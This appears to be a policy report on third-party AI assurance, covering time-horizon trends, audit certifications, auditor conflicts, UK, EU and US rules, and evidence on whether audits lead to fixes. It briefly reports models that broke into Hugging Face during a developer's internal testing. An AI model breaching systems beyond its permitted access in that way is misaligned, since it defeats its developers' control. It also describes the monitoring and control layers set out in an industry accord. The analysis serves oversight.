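Conclusions about what AI can do go out of date unusually quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to about a tenfold increase in a year (2^(12/3.6)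 ≈ 10).

An assessor can use the trend to set an expiry date for a conclusion. Suppose the best available models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack that would take an expert 10 hours, and a seriously damaging version would take 40. Models would reach 40 hours after two doublings, so a report that concludes the damaging attack is out of reach should expire in about seven months at the latest. It should expire sooner because a 40-hour horizon means models succeed in half of all attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. Cyberattacks may also follow a different trend from METR's tasks.

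The time horizon is less certain than its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon in the example were 23 hours instead of 10, the gap would close in under three months. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but he couldn't test this.

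These figures describe the best models over time. A single model with fixed weights doesn't improve with them, so the supplier's assistant won't rank letters differently because a competitor's model has improved. But its security result will become outdated, since attackers can switch to the better model the day it comes out.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The AICPA, the American accountants' body, is trying to turn frequent rechecking into a standard product. In October 2026, it announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

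The offering pairs two existing assessments. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the criteria for those controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and to the criteria for describing the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Readers who compare SOC 2 reports from different years should therefore check which edition of the criteria each accountant used.

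AIUC-1 covers the AI agent itself. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, safety and reliability. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, one of its auditors. A certificate should therefore name the edition of the standard as well as the agent.

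AIUC has a strong commercial interest in the result. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them an incentive to test well that the rating agencies lacked. But it applies only to losses that AIUC has insured, and a household that loses electricity may never make a claim.

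The company being certified also decides which agent to submit. KPMG announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certified "AI capability". CFO Dive reports that the certificate covers one internal agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that certification is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk. A client who took the certificate as an assessment of all of KPMG's AI would be making the mistake that Desai describes.

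Quarterly retesting is a clear improvement on a yearly audit, but it can't replace checks triggered by events. If a model is updated ten times a year, two or three updates would typically go live between retests. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask which model version AIUC tested and whether it is still in use.

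## Who may assess, and when the law requires it

In most places, anyone can sell an AI audit. An accountant needs a licence to audit a listed company, but a firm may not need one to assess the invented energy supplier's assistant. The supplier therefore has to judge the assessor before relying on the assessment.

### What makes an assessor credible

A credible assessor is competent, independent of the organisation under assessment, able to access the evidence, and free to publish unwelcome results. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, if the supplier can block the report, the regulator and the debt advice charity gain nothing from the assessor's skill.

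Competent assessors are scarce because the four domains require such different skills. The UK government's roadmap describes research with the Alan Turing Institute on the skills AI auditors need. All auditors need to understand risk, regulation and their sector, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need to know more about complex AI systems. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, because relevant courses are expensive and few are practical enough.

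The supplier will probably need a team of assessors, and should ask bidders who will do each part of the work. It could also test every bidder with a practice file that contains deliberate errors, such as an approval dated seven hours after the release it was meant to authorise.

The assessor's access and right to publish depend on the contract. It should list the systems, records and staff that the assessor can reach, and let the assessor publish the conclusion, scope and exclusions whatever the result. It should also require a public notice if either side ends the work early. Otherwise the supplier could cancel an assessment that was going badly and nobody outside would know.

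### Who pays and who designed the controls

The company being assessed usually pays the assessor, who wants to be hired again. Even without outright dishonesty, this can lead the assessor to accept a narrow scope or describe a serious finding in mild words.

The pressure grows as an assessor depends more on one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when one public-interest client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row. A firm specialising in frontier AI would find it hard to stay under that threshold because so few companies build the most capable models. If it audited six of them for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its income.

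The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that auditors also have a reputation to lose, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The threat of collapse may deter some auditors, but it didn't protect Enron's investors. Andersen approved the books despite its very valuable reputation. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company.

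A company can also shop around for a lenient auditor, and the public sees only the auditor it hires. If each of five candidates has an independent 30% chance of being lenient, the company has an 83% chance of finding at least one lenient auditor (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83).

An assessor who helped design the controls has a different conflict. Suppose a consultancy wrote the supplier's policy on model updates, and the policy doesn't stop the software from switching versions automatically. If the consultancy later assesses the policy, it can report this flaw only by telling its client that its own advice was bad. Desai raises the same concern about firms that help design an AI developer's safety controls. She has a commercial interest, because stricter rules on who may assess would probably exclude some competitors of her assurance firm, Schellman. The concern is still sound, since accountants have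 long had rules against auditing their own work.

### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest. Assessors can publish their fees, other work for the client, investments and previous jobs. *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's frontier AI law by Singer and colleagues, discloses in its notes that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers at OpenAI, and another writer at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law. Readers can then take those moves into account. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and a customer who learns that an assessor earns 40% of its income from one developer can't easily work out how far to discount the report.

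Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The wait makes it harder for an auditor to please a future employer, or for a former employee to judge recent colleagues. It also keeps scarce experts out of the work they know best. Suppose 200 people are qualified to audit frontier developers and 20 of them move between the two fields each year. A two-year cooling-off period would keep about 40 of them waiting at any time, a fifth of the total. A less restrictive version would bar people only from auditing their former employer.

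Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't pick an auditor who will accept easier terms. Standard terms are less flexible, however, and an unusual system may need different ones.

Pooled funding deals with payment more directly, because companies pay into a common fund that someone else uses to choose and pay the auditors. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that such arrangements can make reports more truthful. But somebody has to run the fund, set the fees and match auditors to systems, and could match them poorly, for example by assigning a hardware specialist to examine a hiring tool. Companies may also resist paying for an auditor they didn't choose.

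Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites CNN's report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA supervises American brokers, who fund it through fees, and a government agency supervises FINRA. Government supervision would matter even more for AI, because a body with only a few large funders would depend heavily on each one.

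Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This is the strongest remedy because it can catch a bad audit whatever caused it, but it is also the most expensive. The PCAOB spends several hundred million dollars a year, and an AI equivalent would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

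Many contributors to that proposal work for organisations that already assess AI or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain if demand for audits grows. For a company the size of the energy supplier, disclosure and a ban on assessing one's own designs are probably enough. For frontier developers, pooled funding or outside oversight seems worth the cost, because the fees are large and assessors have few such clients.

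### Three routes to quality in the UK

The UK's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, according to the government's September 2025 roadmap. The government acknowledges that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Some certifications of competence in AI assurance existed at the time, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

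The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Route | What it vouches for | Main benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills | Buyers can see who is qualified | Training and qualifications barely exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms work consistently | Slow and costly; may suggest agreement that doesn't exist |
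| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Buyers can look up accredited firms | Few standards to accredit firms against |

It chose to start with professional certification because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Experience in cybersecurity supports some of this caution. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms. A certified method is also hard to change, a serious drawback when new attacks appear every month.

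The choice is reasonable, but qualified people can still work for a firm with a conflict of interest. Accreditation covers the firm's impartiality as well as its competence, so the government will eventually need both.

The roadmap assigned the groundwork to a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In the first year, the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework and map the information that assessors need from their clients. After that, it would work towards a certification or registration scheme, possibly starting with auditors. A buyer who meets a "certified AI assurance professional" should therefore ask who issued the certificate and what the test involved. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

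### ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation

Companies can have their AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

The certifier has to show that both AI and auditing are understood by its auditors, the staff who review applications and those who decide whether to grant the certificate. The standard also covers how much time an audit needs, which makes it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a two-day visit to a company with hundreds of AI systems.

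The general standard sets the main rules on independence. A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems, and a person who advised a client must wait at least two years before auditing it. Someone outside the audit team must make the final decision. The consultancy that wrote the energy supplier's update policy would not meet these rules.

An accreditation body such as UKAS checks that the certifier meets the standards. When the UK roadmap came out, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. A buyer can ask to see the certifier's accreditation and check that it covers AI management systems, since a certifier may be accredited only for another field, such as environmental management.

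These rules make a certificate more credible, but the client still pays the certifier. A body that meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 has shown that it can judge a management system, but it may still be unable to write 200 attacks on a language model.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. Where it requires an outside assessor, that assessor must be a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to check products. A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and must not have helped design the system.

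| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, with official EU standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, with those standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as CV-sorting and credit scoring | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

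None of the Act's assessment duties for high-risk systems applies yet, although existing product laws already require outside checks on many medical devices. If technical standards are still missing when the rules for listed uses begin in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body for the assessment.

A provider that assesses its own system must still compile a technical file and sign a declaration that the system complies, and the authorities can inspect the file later. But nobody independent has to check the system before it goes on sale, so a mistake in a CV-sorting tool could affect thousands of applicants before any outside review. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Certificates from notified bodies can last four years for listed uses and five for regulated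 products, which is a long time for systems that may change every month.

The Act doesn't require outside audits of general-purpose models either. Developers of the most capable ones must test them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

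Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong, but the Commission uses them when it chooses rather than on a yearly schedule.

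### State laws in the United States

The clearest legal duty is in Illinois, where the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act also sets rules on access to the audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish. The coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill, so it is well informed about the act but not impartial.

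| Law | Outside audit required? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly | Covers frontier developers |
| California SB 53 | No | Developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| California SB 813 | No | Working groups draw up standards for independent verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | No | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone else from offering AI audits |
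| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents; a new state office oversees them |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | A state commission recommends how to license auditors |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly | Covers bias in automated hiring tools |

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. That order makes sense, because a duty to hire an auditor means little if anyone can claim to be one. But registration alone doesn't prove competence, so the system depends heavily on the working groups' standards. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

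New York City's law is much narrower, but it shows that a legislature can define an auditor's independence. Someone cannot audit a hiring tool if they helped to use, develop or distribute it, or if they work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

No federal law requires an outside audit of an AI model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has no legal force. Its definition of AI includes any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. A duty that applied to everything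 in that definition would cover an American version of the hardship assistant as well as frontier models. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, and if it succeeds, it could remove the Illinois audit duty.

The main federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, which Trump published on Truth Social. He signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

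The fullest account of the wording is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and stop them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
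3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The text adds that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, and that the companies will take them regardless.

The accord contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. The Jerusalem Post also covered the meeting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced it in the list of companies.

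| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under Stan's timetable, the companies would also hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. An auditor who arrives early could help make those standards stricter, but would then be assessing rules they had helped write.

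The wording of the third layer leaves another gap. An auditor who checks only whether controls work "as intended" could approve a weak control. For example, the energy supplier's staff could carry out their daily check of low-ranked letters without fail and still miss most dangerous rankings.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise through audits of very different quality. Desai has a commercial interest here, since she sells the kind of accredited service that would fill this gap, but the accord's text supports her objection.

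There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Even so, public dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

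### Whether audits should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory audits is that companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. xAI had one of the lowest transparency scores in 2025 and was not among the four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot. It later joined the accord, which shows that voluntary schemes can reach reluctant companies, but xAI can still choose a friendly auditor and keep the results private. Internal warnings aren't an adequate substitute for outside checks. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. A legal duty would also keep careful companies from falling behind rivals that skip the expense.

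Critics can reply that the standards aren't ready. If a law fixes today's methods, auditors may spend years on tests that newer attacks and models have made obsolete. The UK government had this worry about certifying assurance processes. A law can avoid much of the problem by specifying who may audit, what access auditors get and what they must publish, while leaving the choice of tests to standards that experts can update quickly.

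Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a basic audit of a frontier developer is $300,000, which is 15% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $2 million. A simpler system would cost less to assess, but some costs are fixed, so a universal duty would favour large companies. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk and remain affordable for smaller developers. Illinois limits its duty to frontier developers, who can easily afford an audit.

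A compulsory audit could also leave more dangerous AI systems in use if buyers rely on it and stop doing their own checks. Suppose ten of every 100 systems on sale are dangerous, and buyers' checks catch six of them, leaving four in use. A new law then requires an audit that catches half of the dangerous systems. If buyers keep checking and still catch six in ten of the dangerous systems that remain, two stay in use. If they stop checking, five stay in use, one more than before the law.

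These objections are stronger against a broad duty with vague requirements than against audits of frontier developers, where the possible harm is greatest and the cost matters least. For other high-risk uses, public buyers can act before legislatures do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. A hospital or ministry can require an audit in its next contract and change the requirement in the following one if the tests prove poor.

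## Whether assessments change what organisations do

An assessment protects people only if it finds a real problem, the organisation fixes that problem, and less harm follows. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The invented energy supplier's assessor could correctly report that letters can expose other customers' records, and the supplier could file the report and change nothing. Or the supplier could fix the leak without preventing any harm, because no fraudster would have exploited it.

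Many assessments have found real problems, but the evidence on whether organisations fix them is limited and mostly discouraging. There is almost no evidence on whether AI assurance reduces harm. Kim and colleagues, whose two pilots found several problems, say that long-term, large-scale studies are still needed to establish whether their method is useful in practice.

### Testing real products in Singapore

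The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how outsiders can test AI products that people already use. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just the model or the paperwork.

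A permanent successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that 30 applications had been tested by May 2026. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The latest group included a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, a chatbot that gives children early emotional support, and a bank's internal assistant that has to understand Thai, English and mixtures of the two.

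Running the tests was often easier than deciding what to test for. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS says that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI found that companies had to define good behaviour as carefully as bad behaviour, and Matthew Dodgson of PwC adds that companies' internal standards are often subjective. The same difficulty arises with the hardship assistant, because an assessor can't measure how often it misses urgent letters until someone has decided which letters are urgent.

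The Singapore scheme shows that outsiders can test many kinds of application, but because of its design, it provides little evidence about lasting change. Companies volunteer, so those that expect an embarrassing result can choose not to apply. Participants choose their tester through commercial discussions and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication, which is long enough to find a fault but too short to learn whether a fix lasts.

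### How AI developers respond to outside findings

The best evidence on fixes comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

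Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

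The study found a documented response to 14% of findings, but companies may have acted on some of the other 86%. A developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as having no documented response. For example, if developers fixed half of the problems but publicly credited the evaluator for only 28% of those fixes, the study would find a response to 14% of findings. Companies have a reason to stay quiet, since crediting an outsider means admitting that their own tests missed something. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, also have no complete fix.

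The figure is still a problem for assurance, because a hospital choosing a model can't take into account a fix that the developer hasn't disclosed. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. If developers had to follow such procedures, their silence would be much more informative.

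A developer could fix everything evaluators found and still cause harm that the evaluators had no chance to find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, whereas outsiders have mostly tested models just before deployment. Assessing how well a developer responds to findings therefore also requires knowing what evaluators had access to.

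### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to study the effects of compulsory audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The law requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

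For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the published audits in late 2023. The students searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

Nobody could tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer with no published audit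 might use no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can't tell compliance from a breach. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that responded said the law didn't apply to them.

Withholding a bad audit result can be cheaper for an organisation than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

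In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Both results can hold because one audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. The later collection was also larger.

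The audits were often weak. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result greatly. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, or rise to 1.2 if all 50 were women who advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others. Some auditors used invented data, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats real people.

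Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city agency responsible. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes. It now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026), so the early results may understate what the law can achieve.

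Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. If recruiters now read the applications themselves, they may be fairer or more biased than the software, and no law requires anyone to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

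### Assurance as performance

Critics argue that a company can use assurance to impress outsiders without changing its practices, by choosing narrow criteria and a friendly assessor and publishing only the favourable parts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

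The New York audits partly support this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that marked tools as "passed" but had never published a failure. If one tool in five would fail a fair audit, 20 tools in a row would pass only about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). Either the tools were unusually good, the audits were lenient, or clients kept the failures private.

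The same worry applies to frontier AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were the developers' own. Developers also funded some of the outside evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, have an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the rules can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. Readers can take little reassurance from rules with these gaps, even though the gaps don't prove that anyone has exploited them.

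Giving assessors deeper access might make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing assessors alongside a company's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo expects assessors who go to Friday drinks with the staff to find it harder to criticise them. But he also thinks assessors need access to people above all, because receiving a million documents is as useless to them as receiving none. Rotating assessors and having someone who never visits the company review their conclusions could preserve this access while limiting friendships with staff.

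Defenders can reply that even a flawed audit leaves evidence that others can use. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the New York audits only because the law had made employers publish the results. Many employers also published low ratios, which they wouldn't have done if the audits were only for show. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside tests help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. OpenAI benefits from being believed, but the Belfer study identified 25 significant findings that received a specific, documented response, so outside evaluations sometimes lead to action.

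Both sides are partly right. Whether an assessment changes anything depends mainly on what happens after a bad result. A reader can ask a company to name one product that it delayed, changed or withdrew because of an assessment, and ask the assessor to confirm it. The number of assessments is a poor substitute for such an example. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that when a state audit found room for improvement in how New York City governs its own AI, a city spokesperson pointed to the record number of algorithmic tools in the city's annual report. That number could rise because agencies report more honestly or because they use more AI, and neither would show that the tools treat people better.

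### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing companies that have assurance with companies that don't can overstate its effect, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Suppose there are 50 careful companies with one incident a year each and 50 careless ones with three, and assurance has no effect. If 40 of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones volunteer, the assured group will average 1.4 incidents and the rest 2.6, so assurance will appear to cut incidents by almost half.

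Most assessment reports are also private, so researchers can't check which findings led to fixes. Incident counts can be misleading. If an assessor persuades the energy supplier to keep better logs, the supplier will record more incidents, even if fewer people come to harm.

Finally, severe harms are rare, so it takes many organisations to show whether assurance reduces them. Suppose that energy suppliers with similar assistants each wrongly cut off one household on medical equipment every two years on average, and that assurance halves the rate. In a year, 20 suppliers without assurance would have about ten such cases and 20 with it would have about five. That difference could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 100 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

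### A study that could settle it

A better study would introduce assurance in stages and decide the order by lottery. Suppose a regulator wants 60 similar energy suppliers to have their AI assistants assessed, but there aren't enough assessors to do them all at once. Some suppliers would have to wait anyway.

| Suppliers | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
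| Group A (20) | Not yet assessed | Assessed | Assessed | Assessed |
| Group B (20) | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed | Assessed | Assessed |
| Group C (20) | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed | Not yet assessed | Assessed |

The lottery prevents careful suppliers from choosing to join the first group. Comparing groups within the same six months also separates the effect of assurance from anything that affects every supplier, such as a cold winter or a better language model.

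The researchers should measure outcomes themselves, in the same way at every supplier. To avoid relying on suppliers' logs, they could phone a random sample of disconnected households in all three groups and ask about medical equipment. Severe cases are rare, so they should also measure something more frequent, such as how often each system misses an urgent letter. In each period, they could test a copy of every supplier's system on 100 new urgent letters. If assurance cut the miss rate from 4% to 2%, 20 assessed suppliers would miss about 40 letters and 20 unassessed ones about 80. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if suppliers were otherwise alike, but differences between them would make the result less certain.

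The results would distinguish between the three steps. If assessors reported many faults but miss rates stayed the same, suppliers would not be fixing the faults that mattered. If miss rates fell but wrongful disconnections didn't, either the study would be too small to detect a drop or the assessors would be working on the wrong part of the process.

A randomised trial can test whether assessments change what organisations do. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked for a random group of factories, and those factories then cut their pollution. This suggests that better audits can reduce harm, but Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters, so voluntary AI assessments may have less effect.

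The design has two weaknesses. If several suppliers buy the same language model, its developer may respond to a fault found at one supplier by fixing it for all of them, which would make assurance look less effective than it is. There are also too few frontier developers to divide into groups, so for them researchers could randomise findings instead. Evaluators would send every finding to the developer, but a lottery would decide which ones came with a deadline and a public retest. After three months, the evaluators would privately retest the rest, which would also reveal the unannounced fixes that the Belfer study couldn't count. The most dangerous findings should stay out of the lottery and get a deadline automatically.
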